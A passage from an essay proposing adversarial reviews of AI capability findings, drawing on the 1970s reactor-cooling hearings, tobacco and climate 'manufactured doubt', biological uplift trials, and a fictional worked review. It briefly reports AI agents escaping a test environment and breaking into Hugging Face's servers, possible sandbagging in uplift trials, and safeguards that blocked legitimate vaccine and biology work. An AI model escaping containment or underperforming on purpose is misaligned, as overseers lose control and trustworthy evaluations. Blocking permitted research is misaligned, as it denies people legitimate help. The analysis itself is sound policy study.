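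*Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness* (Finlayson, 1975), a review at the California Institute of Technology, supported part of that complaint. Finlayson used testimony from all the main participants, and General Electric, Westinghouse, the AEC, Ford and Kendall commented on a draft. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had listed fifteen quantities that might be less conservative, or less on the side of safety, than the AEC assumed. Finlayson examined essentially all of them and recommended more conservative criteria, especially for how quickly water must refill the core and carry heat away, along with more large-scale tests. He also suggested design changes to make the cooling systems more reliable.

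The AEC kept licensing plants during the hearing. In autumn 1972 it told its local boards to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with seventeen new plants, saying that the country needed them and that they were safe enough. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the national hearing mainly to get the issue out of the local ones. There was a legitimate reason for a single hearing, since sixty groups could otherwise have fought over the same calculations plant by plant. But the intervenors had given up their strongest leverage, the power to hold up individual licences, and the AEC did not pause licensing in return. The terms of an AI review should therefore state whether the developer can release the model, or a more capable successor, before the judges have finished.

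### What happened to the AEC and its witnesses

The hearing probably changed the AEC more than it changed the criteria. In May 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned within weeks at her demand. Critics had long accused the division of neglecting that research in favour of the breeder reactor, which is meant to produce more fuel than it uses. Walker and Wellock confirm that the AEC had moved money from safety research to the breeder. Congress then split up the AEC, and in January 1975 its regulatory work passed to the new NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. Disputes over radiation limits and waste, among others, also contributed to the AEC's end.

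The insiders fared less well. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, as the hearing was beginning, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Rosen said he had to consider the move a promotion, but that if such things happened often in an organisation, "you'd have to wonder". He later left the AEC. Haire lost his position after testifying and received a job in "program development". Officials denied any reprisal, but the president of Aerojet Nuclear had already warned that he could not guarantee the position of employees whose comments soured relations with the AEC. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, transferred staff who had displeased Shaw to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not control, in order to protect them.

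James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman until January 1973, had asked Weinberg to tell his scientists to present their views "fully and without reservation". But an AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a list of advice for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy". Schlesinger's assurance was also of limited use to any scientist whose immediate manager controlled the research budget.

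### What later tests showed

The large experiment that the AEC had planned since the early 1960s finally tested emergency cooling with a nuclear core in 1978. The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor in Idaho had a thermal power of 55 megawatts and simulated accidents in a typical plant of 3,300 megawatts (Physics Today, 1975). In its first two simulations of a large pipe break, in December 1978 and May 1979, emergency water cooled the core, and the cladding stayed about 1,000°F or more below the 2,200°F limit. The reactor was far less powerful than a real plant and was not running at full power, and researchers debated whether instruments attached to the outside of the tubes had helped cool them. Still, the results were much better than the small-scale tests of 1970 had led people to fear.

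Given these tests, the AEC was probably right that emergency cooling would work after a large break, but the intervenors were right that the AEC had not shown this in 1971. Judges of an AI finding should likewise record how well the evidence supports it separately from their best guess about the model.

The hearings concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, and they examined whether the emergency cooling equipment would work much more closely than whether operators would use it correctly. In the serious accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and water escaped slowly. Operators misunderstood their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation reached the public. An AI review confined to the developer's threat model could similarly miss other kinds of failure.

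By 1988 the NRC had enough research to let companies use realistic models with an allowance for uncertainty, instead of the deliberately pessimistic assumptions of 1973. The *Compendium of ECCS (Emergency Core Cooling Systems) research*, which covers work by the NRC and others, describes the basic requirement that companies still had to meet, which was to show that cladding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen production would stay within limits after a pipe break. The 2,200°F limit did not change in 1988 and was still in the rules when President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025.

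### The dismissals at OpenAI

The reactor hearings suggest that the best evidence against a finding may come from the proponent's own staff. Ford and Kendall contributed a good deal of analysis, but Rosen, Lauben, Rittenhouse and Haire knew things that no outsider could have worked out from published reports. AI companies employ people with similar inside knowledge, and outside reviewers already depend on them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how exposed these employees can be and how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a case.

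OpenAI asked METR to investigate how its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager.

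OpenAI said the three had broken its confidentiality rules. In a statement that day, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, it said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that OpenAI did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

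The researchers gave a different account in a four-page letter on October 8 and in their own posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its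 work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

These accounts can't all be complete, but outsiders have little basis for choosing between them. OpenAI may have had good evidence against only one of the three. Wang's case, as she describes it, has nothing to do with METR, so a single explanation may not fit everyone. A company is also entitled to dismiss staff who mishandle confidential information, including those involved in safety work.

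The dispute therefore only partly supports the lesson from the reactor hearings. Anyone can read Rosen's memo or Lauben's testimony and judge whether the objection was sound. The public quarrel at OpenAI has mostly been about the researchers' conduct, not evidence that a particular safety finding was wrong. It is stronger evidence of the risks of acting as a company's link to an outside reviewer. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees who are unsure what they may disclose may now tell evaluators less. On October 31 The Next Web reported that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

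### Protecting insiders who take part in a review

California's Senate Bill 53 bars large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The law also suits an employee who discovers something alarming better than one like Lauben, who thought a number needed a wider margin. Most of what an opposing team needs to hear is doubts like his.

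A regulator could add these rules to the terms of each review:

1. Everyone who contributed to the finding states in writing which parts they support and which they do not. This puts Cherry's question to the whole team, and nobody has to volunteer by raising a hand.
2. The opposing team chooses whom to interview, including former employees, and managers and company lawyers stay out of the room. The employee may bring a lawyer of their own.
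3. Before the interviews, the regulator issues written permission covering what staff may share. The developer can't discipline anyone for sharing it with the team, which is bound by the protective order.
4. The developer keeps every draft of its test reports, with managers' comments. The team can then see whether an editor removed speculation or an inconvenient result.
5. For two years, a developer that dismisses, demotes or transfers a participant gives that person and the regulator its reasons and evidence in writing within five working days. An independent adjudicator then decides whether it would have done the same if the person had never taken part.

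Transfers belong in the fifth rule because the AEC silenced or sidelined people without dismissing them. Cutting the funding for someone's experiments can have the same effect, so a developer should have to report that too. If OpenAI had worked under these rules, Korbak could have pointed to written permission, and OpenAI could have shown an adjudicator where he exceeded it, if he did. Someone outside the dispute would then have seen the evidence, though the public might never have.

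Insiders' testimony still needs checking, because insiders may hold a grudge against a manager, want more money for their own research, or know one test well and the rest of the finding poorly. Lauben's claim was useful because other people could rerun the program with the lower figure. An opposing team that hears a similar doubt from a developer's employee should turn it into a test, so that the argument depends on the result rather than the employee's word.

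## Weighing the evidence: worst-case estimates and manufactured doubt

Judges of a capability finding will usually have some doubt left after the tests and the questioning, and they can misuse it in two opposite ways. Worst-case drift is the tendency of reviewers to present the worst possibility as the likely one. They begin by saying that nobody can rule a danger out, and people end up planning as if it were probable, as Team B did with Soviet submarine detection. Manufactured doubt is criticism organised to make sound evidence of harm look unsettled and so delay action. Critics go from saying that the evidence is not certain to claiming that nobody has shown any harm.

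### The tobacco companies

In December 1953, after new research linked cigarettes to cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and sought help from a public relations firm. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying that experts disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and promising to pay for research. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The companies funded real scientists, many of whom studied other possible causes of disease, and then cited the research as a sign that the question was still open.

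The epidemiologist David Michaels took the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from the words "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. He found campaigns similar to the tobacco industry's in defence of asbestos, lead and other hazardous materials. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades.

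Many of the tobacco industry's statements were true. A statistical link alone does not prove a cause, most smokers never get lung cancer, and some people who have never smoked do. The industry created doubt by demanding a certainty that no study could supply. A regulator can guard against this by asking critics, before any new test, what result would change their minds. An AI developer that disputes an evaluator's finding of danger should answer the same question. The developer may be right that the trial was too small or its tasks unrealistic, but it should then say what size of trial, on which tasks, would be enough.

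### The climate red team and the Climate Working Group

Critics of the scientific consensus on climate change have twice tried to set up an opposing team inside the US government. In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, a former Energy Department official, proposed in the Wall Street Journal that a "red team" write a critique of a major climate assessment. A "blue team" would rebut it, and the two would exchange further documents while a commission moderated and held hearings. Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took up the idea and suggested televising the debate. Many climate scientists objected that peer review already tested their work, and that a staged contest would make a small minority look like half the field. The White House chief of staff, John Kelly, opposed the plan, and it had been dropped by early 2018.

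In March 2025 the Energy Department formed a Climate Working Group of five people known for doubting parts of the consensus: Koonin, the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, and the economist Ross McKitrick. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked them himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Their report, published that July, argued that warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The EPA cited it 22 times in a proposal to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", which says that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and is the basis for federal limits on emissions.

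More than 85 scientists soon published a rebuttal accusing the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting other people's research. In September the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the reactor cooling criteria fifty years earlier, had already sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* sets out the case. The plaintiffs relied on the same advisory committee law as the challengers to Kennedy's vaccine panel, and argued that the department had ignored the law's requirements for openness and balance. The government claimed an exemption for groups that only exchange facts or information. On September 17, 2025, Judge William Young rejected that claim, but he refused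 an immediate injunction, partly because the plaintiffs could later challenge any rule based on the report. The government then stopped contesting the violation, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On January 30, 2026, Young declared that the department had broken the law in how it formed and ran the group, but he did not rule on the group's science.

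The lawsuit also brought out emails, and the Environmental Defense Fund, which was on the winning side, quoted some of them in *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). In April 2025 a department official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. According to another message, the EPA would wait for their work and include it in its rulemaking. One member said it would be "more complex" to argue that science since 2010 had invalidated the finding. The members therefore knew, before they had finished their report, which decision it was meant to support.

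The group's defenders have a reasonable case for contesting a consensus. Large assessments are collective summaries that can hide real disagreement, and researchers with unpopular opinions have few chances to influence them. The group complained in its report, for example, that too many studies relied on an extreme scenario for future emissions, and some mainstream researchers had said the same. Wright wrote that he had not controlled the group's conclusions, and the department invited public comments on the report. The five members had also argued openly for their views for years, so they were sincere dissenters, who seem to make listeners think harder.

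But officials can organise sincere critics for a purpose, and this group fits the definition of manufactured doubt better than its members' sincerity would suggest. The department kept the red team from Koonin's 2017 plan and left out the blue team and the commission. The EPA cited the group's arguments before anybody outside the government could answer them. If climate scientists had replied first and neutral judges had reported on the exchange, the process would probably have removed many of the errors and might have kept the valid complaint about scenarios.

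The ruling also raises a practical problem for any US regulator that wants an opposing team, because such a team is one-sided by design and the law requires balance. The safest course is probably to make the opposing team, the proponent's experts and the judges parts of a single review, with public membership and records, so that the balance requirement applies to the review as a whole.

### Who gains from each kind of error

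The first argument for pushing a review of AI findings towards danger is that developers gain from low readings, which let them sell their models sooner and with fewer restrictions. Weak elicitation also hides ability, so an outsider who pushes for a higher reading may only be correcting an existing bias. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that a model may underperform if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial, a study of how much AI improves what people can do. The paper suggests this as a possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results.

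Other people gain from alarm. Evaluators win grants and contracts partly because funders believe that AI is dangerous. A developer that warns about its own model also advertises the model's power, and it may hope for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. These motives are hard to prove. Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. In Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that the company had partly brought this on itself, noting that its chief executive had just compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and called for regulation. If that is right, Anthropic's warnings helped cause the temporary loss of a product, so the case is poor evidence that developers benefit from raising alarm.

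Needless restrictions also burden people outside the industry. A scientist who answered the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine tried three AI systems for help with the design. In the essay *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, the scientist asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict research meant to prevent disease. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes user reports that the model's safeguards had flagged structural biology, ordinary programming and cybersecurity teaching materials as high-risk.

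### The dispute over biological uplift

When Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, according to its *Activating ASL-3 protections*. The company's policy required them for any model that it had not determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and it said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below. Anthropic was guarding against a worst case without claiming that the model was probably dangerous. Epoch AI similarly found no strong evidence in the existing evaluations that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought Anthropic's decision was "largely justified".

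Stronger evidence came from a trial that began the next month, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models during eight weeks of laboratory work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

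The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which counts strongly against a fivefold benefit but is compatible with a doubling. When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone could cite real figures from the trial to manufacture doubt, by reporting that it found no uplift, or drift toward the worst case, by reporting that AI may nearly triple a novice's chances.

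Experts had expected AI to help much more than it did in the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would succeed. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%. Those figures imply that AI would raise success by only about a third, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, so the virologists seem to have overestimated the novices more than the AI, even though their forecasts look like worst-case drift. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, a sensibly small change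 after one trial.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicated this result by re-examining the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, the original coding implied that 56 people with AI had got the planning right, and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate among those with a good plan could be as high as 41%. The models had given a lot of bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Lack of hands-on skill therefore explained less of the failure than it had seemed to, and better models could prevent some of the rest.

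Trials of other tasks and dangers have had different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on problems they could solve at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's study of planning for four kinds of weapon, confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The researchers defined material uplift separately from the results, and they recommend setting such criteria in advance, which leaves less room to argue about what a result means.

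Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how easily a lack of evidence can be read as evidence of safety. The developer ran a small trial to test whether its Beam model helped novices plan biological misuse more than a competing model did. It acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that there was a significant outlier, but still wrote that it could only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A trial too small to find a difference can't establish that, and even a much larger trial couldn't establish it by comparing two models, since both might help. The developer seems simply to have made a mistake, and there is no reason to suspect a campaign to manufacture doubt.

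On the evidence so far, the AI models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory. That does not make Anthropic's precaution a mistake, because nobody had these results in May 2025 and the main trial did not cover experts. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's researchers, notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial and argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to develop. By August 2026, Anthropic's own assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon.

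### Setting a cut-off from the cost of each error

Whether a precaution makes sense depends on what each kind of mistake would cost as well as on the probability of danger. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a needless safeguard and *M* the cost of a missed danger. If the regulator requires the safeguard, its expected loss from a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't, the expected loss is *p* × *M*. The safeguard is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger, which works out as

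*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

| Cost of a missed danger compared with a needless safeguard | Require the safeguard when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 16.7% |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% |
| 100 times as high | 1.0% |

Criminal courts lean the other way. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this maxim, *F* is ten times *M*, so a conviction requires a probability of guilt above 91%.

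With *M* at 20 times *F*, the rule is already very cautious. At the cut-off, the regulator accepts twenty needless safeguards for every one that turns out to be needed. Suppose the judges' best estimate of the probability of danger is 2%. Requiring the safeguard then has an expected loss of 0.98*F*, against 0.4*F* for leaving it off, so the regulator should leave it off. If the opposing team says the probability could be as high as 10%, and the judges adopt that figure to be safe, the regulator will require the safeguard. On the judges' best estimate, that more than doubles the expected loss.

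The judges have counted caution twice, once in the cut-off and once in the estimate. Raising an estimate from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds of danger by about 5.4, which has the same effect on the decision as raising *M* from 20 to 109 times *F*. If the judges always inflated the odds by that much, the regulator would act whenever the real probability exceeded 0.9%. The regulator might be right to be that cautious, but then it should say publicly that it considers a missed danger 109 times as bad as a needless safeguard, so that people can dispute the figure.

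Manufactured doubt distorts the same calculation. If the real probability is 10% but the judges treat it as zero because nobody has proved the danger, the regulator accepts an expected loss of 2*F* to avoid one of 0.9*F*.

The judges should still count the worst case, in proportion to its probability. Suppose they think the opposing team's theory has a 10% chance of being right, and that the danger is 40% if it is right and 2% if it is wrong. The weighted average is 5.8%, so the regulator should require the safeguard even though the theory is probably wrong.

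*F* and *M* can change too. Anthropic thought misuse of Fable 5 could be catastrophic, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. If *F* fell by the same proportion and the safeguard still stopped as much misuse, a cut-off of 4.8% would fall to about 0.7%. A more precise safeguard is therefore worth using against a smaller risk. *M* is higher for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't add a safeguard later if a trial goes badly.

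The rule can be abused, because anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by making *M* large enough. The drift toward worst-case estimates can then move from the probability to the cost. The regulator should therefore set the ratio before it sees the evidence and use the same ratio for every developer whose model poses a similar danger. Before setting it, the regulator should hear from people whom needless safeguards would burden, such as vaccine researchers, and from people who worry about attacks.

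### Burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is too thin to decide a question. Anthropic's policy for Opus 4 placed the burden on showing that the model was safe. This is right when a missed danger would do far more harm than a needless safeguard. But the law also has to define how much proof is enough. Developers cannot prove that the risk is zero, so they should have to show that the probability is below the cut-off.

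The blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence. Scientists' strict norms help people with different starting beliefs agree on facts, but they also make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a consensus emerged. According to the blog, evidence about AI will probably never be as robust as the evidence on tobacco or climate, and waiting for evidence that strong could be fatal. But it also argues that loosening the link between policy and science would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI rules.

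A regulator can avoid much of this dilemma by separating the scientific question from the decision. A scientist can report that no trial has shown a biological danger while a regulator requires a safeguard, because a 6% chance of disaster may be well short of proof but still above the threshold for requiring one. The judges should estimate that probability, with a range and their reasons, without biasing it in either direction.

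The opposing team can take a side because its job is to search for evidence, and it need not always argue that a model is dangerous. When a developer or evaluator says a model is dangerous, the team should look for signs of exaggeration. This would give vaccine researchers and other users somebody to argue their case.

The judges should also avoid using "cannot be ruled out" or "not shown" on their own, because readers will take either phrase as confirming what they already expected. For the 2025 laboratory trial, the judges could have written that AI probably helped novices a little, that a fivefold benefit was very unlikely, and that the trial had not tested experts.

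## A worked review of a finding that a model is below a danger threshold

The following review, including its people and results, is fictional. A developer called Alder wants to release a model, Alder 4, and has concluded that it is below a capability threshold for troubleshooting, which means working out why a technical process failed and fixing it. Alder's threat model concerns someone whose attempt at dangerous laboratory work has failed and who has no specialist to ask. The threshold is 50% of the tasks in a standard test. If a model reaches that threshold, Alder may offer the model only to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

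The test uses a computer simulation of a small cheese dairy. Each task gives the model the records of a batch that went wrong, for example, because the milk never set. The model obtains measurements and submits a corrected recipe, and it solves the task if the simulated cheese then comes out right. The simulation can generate as many tasks as needed, and none of them would help an attacker, so both sides can discuss them openly. Only Alder's internal records need a protective order.

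The regulator appoints a referee and an opposing team of three people who doubt the finding for different reasons. The referee manages the schedule and holds all the data. Alder sends the engineer who ran its tests and a senior scientist with authority to concede a point. Four of the seven judges are specialists, and the other three come from nearby fields.

| Days | Who acts | Document |
|---|---|---|
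| 1 | Alder | Filing |
| 2–5 | Referee and Alder | List of gaps in the filing, with Alder's answers |
| 6–9 | Both sides | Signed test agreement |
| 10–26 | Opposing team | Log of every test run |
| 27–30 | Both sides | Results of one follow-up test each |
| 31–33 | Two experts from each side | Joint statement |
| 35 | Judges and experts | Transcript of a half-day hearing |
| 36–40 | Judges | Finding, with any dissent |
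| 42 | Regulator | Decision, with reasons |

The opposing team works for the first five weeks, a total of 15 person-weeks. Alder plans to release the model on day 43, so it has to file as soon as it has a nearly final version. A developer that released a major model every two or three months would be under review for roughly 50% to 70% of the year, which is another reason to review only findings close to a threshold.

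### What Alder files

Alder's filing follows STREAM, a proposed reporting standard with 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability, but expected it to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects.

| STREAM group | What Alder reports |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse troubleshooting help, a sample task with its answer, and what score would rule the ability out |
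| Test construction and grading | 50 random tasks, which the simulation marks as solved or not, and how two dairy technologists checked the simulation |
| Elicitation | The exact version, without safeguards, and three attempts per task |
| Performance | 12 of 50 tasks solved, or 24%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 37% |
| Baseline | Twenty dairy technicians, who solved 62% on average |
| Interpretation | Below the threshold, what would have changed that conclusion, likely progress over six months, nine days to consider the results, and one dissenter among eight staff |

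A reader gives the report a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. A developer can leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that vouches for them in the report.

Real reports have fallen well short of this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three leading models from the spring of 2025. None included full details of elicitation or a concrete account of what would have overturned its conclusions. One omission hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1. But it had used an easier version of the test, in which the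 model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Omissions are also common beyond biology: in EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of results from many kinds of AI test, 78% of results lack at least one detail of the set-up.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if the developer describes it thoroughly. The referee therefore uses it only to check that the filing is complete. The referee notices that Alder has not described the model's tools or explained why it stopped at three attempts. Alder answers that the model could read records and request measurements but could not try out a correction before submitting it, and that its schedule allowed only three attempts. The opposing team can base a test on each answer.

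### Agreeing what would change each side's mind

Before anyone runs another test, the two sides sign an agreement modelled on adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried this themselves and set out a procedure for it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

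Their dispute was about a fictional woman called Linda, whose description makes her sound like a feminist. Many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued that people would stop making this mistake if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda belonged in each category, and worded the question so that nobody could read "and" as "or". Daniel Kahneman expected people to make the mistake anyway. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

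In the first experiment, participants also estimated the number of high school teachers, and the results matched Kahneman's prediction. People given Hertwig's wording estimated 40 feminist bank tellers on average, while another group estimated 25 bank tellers. Hertwig then proposed dropping the question about teachers, and the averages became 22 and 21, so the mistake disappeared. Kahneman proposed a third experiment with five extra items, and the mistake returned.

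Neither man had expected this pattern. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions prevent it. They still disagreed about why. The question remained open, and Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The collaboration did show that a minor feature of the test decided who looked right, which is also a common problem in elicitation.

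Adversarial collaboration has done less for broad questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023. The participants were 11 people who worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent records. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their change of mind.

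Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, while the worriers cared more about progress in making AI safe. A review like Alder's should therefore stick to a narrow claim that a test can settle, and nobody should expect it to reconcile people who disagree about AI in general.

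Alder and the opposing team agree on the following terms, most of which come from Mellers and colleagues:

1. The claim under test is that Alder 4 can solve at least half of all such dairy tasks within ten attempts each, using tools that a competent engineer could build from public software in a month.
2. If the opposing team gets the model to solve 18 or fewer of the 50 tasks, the team will accept Alder's finding. If the model solves 19 or more, Alder will accept that its evidence doesn't support the finding. At 32 or more, Alder will accept that the model has reached the threshold.
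3. Each side gives the referee its predictions in writing, and says how it would explain a result it does not expect.
4. Each side may run one follow-up test after seeing the main result.
5. The referee holds the data, and can publish it even if one side withdraws.

The marks of 18 and 32 come from the Wilson interval, the range of true success rates that fit a score reasonably well. If *p* is the share of tasks solved, *n* the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

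(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

There is a quicker way to check whether the interval includes 50%. A model with a true rate of 50% would solve 25 of the 50 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5 tasks. The interval includes 50% if the score is within 1.96 standard deviations, or about 6.9 tasks, of 25. A score of 18 is just outside that range and 19 is inside. The rule will sometimes fail, because a model with a true rate of 50% would score 18 or lower about 3% of the time.

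### What the opposing team finds

The team gives the model a practice copy of the dairy, where it can try a correction and revise it before submitting. The team refines this tool on 30 separate tasks, because refining it on the test tasks would inflate the score. It then runs the same 50 tasks Alder used, with ten attempts at each, and the model solves 21.

| Run | Tasks solved | 95% interval | Distance below 25 | Chance of so low a score if the true rate is 50% |
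|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12 of 50 | 14% to 37% | 3.7 standard deviations | About 1 in 6,500 |
| Opposing team | 21 of 50 | 29% to 56% | 1.1 standard deviations | About 1 in 6 |

The opposing team's interval includes 50%, while Alder's excludes it. Alder's calculation was correct, but a Wilson interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for weak tools or too few attempts. Alder's interval describes what the model can do with Alder's tools in three attempts, and an attacker could use better tools and make more attempts.

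Combining the two runs would be a mistake, because the weaker run is not evidence about what the model does with better tools and would only dilute the better evidence. The combined result is 33 of 100, with an interval of 25% to 43%, which makes the model seem safely below the threshold.

There is good evidence that the two results differ, even though their intervals overlap between 29% and 37%. Both runs used the same tasks, so the fair comparison is task by task. The opposing team's run solved ten tasks that Alder's had not, and missed one that Alder's had solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

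Alder uses its follow-up to check whether the simulation was too lenient. A dairy technologist who doesn't know which run produced each recipe considers two of the 21 successes doubtful. Without them the score would be 19, which still does not support Alder's finding. The opposing team uses its follow-up to repeat the test with Alder's original tools but allows ten attempts, and the model solves 14. Most of the improvement therefore came from the practice dairy.

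### The joint statement and the hearing

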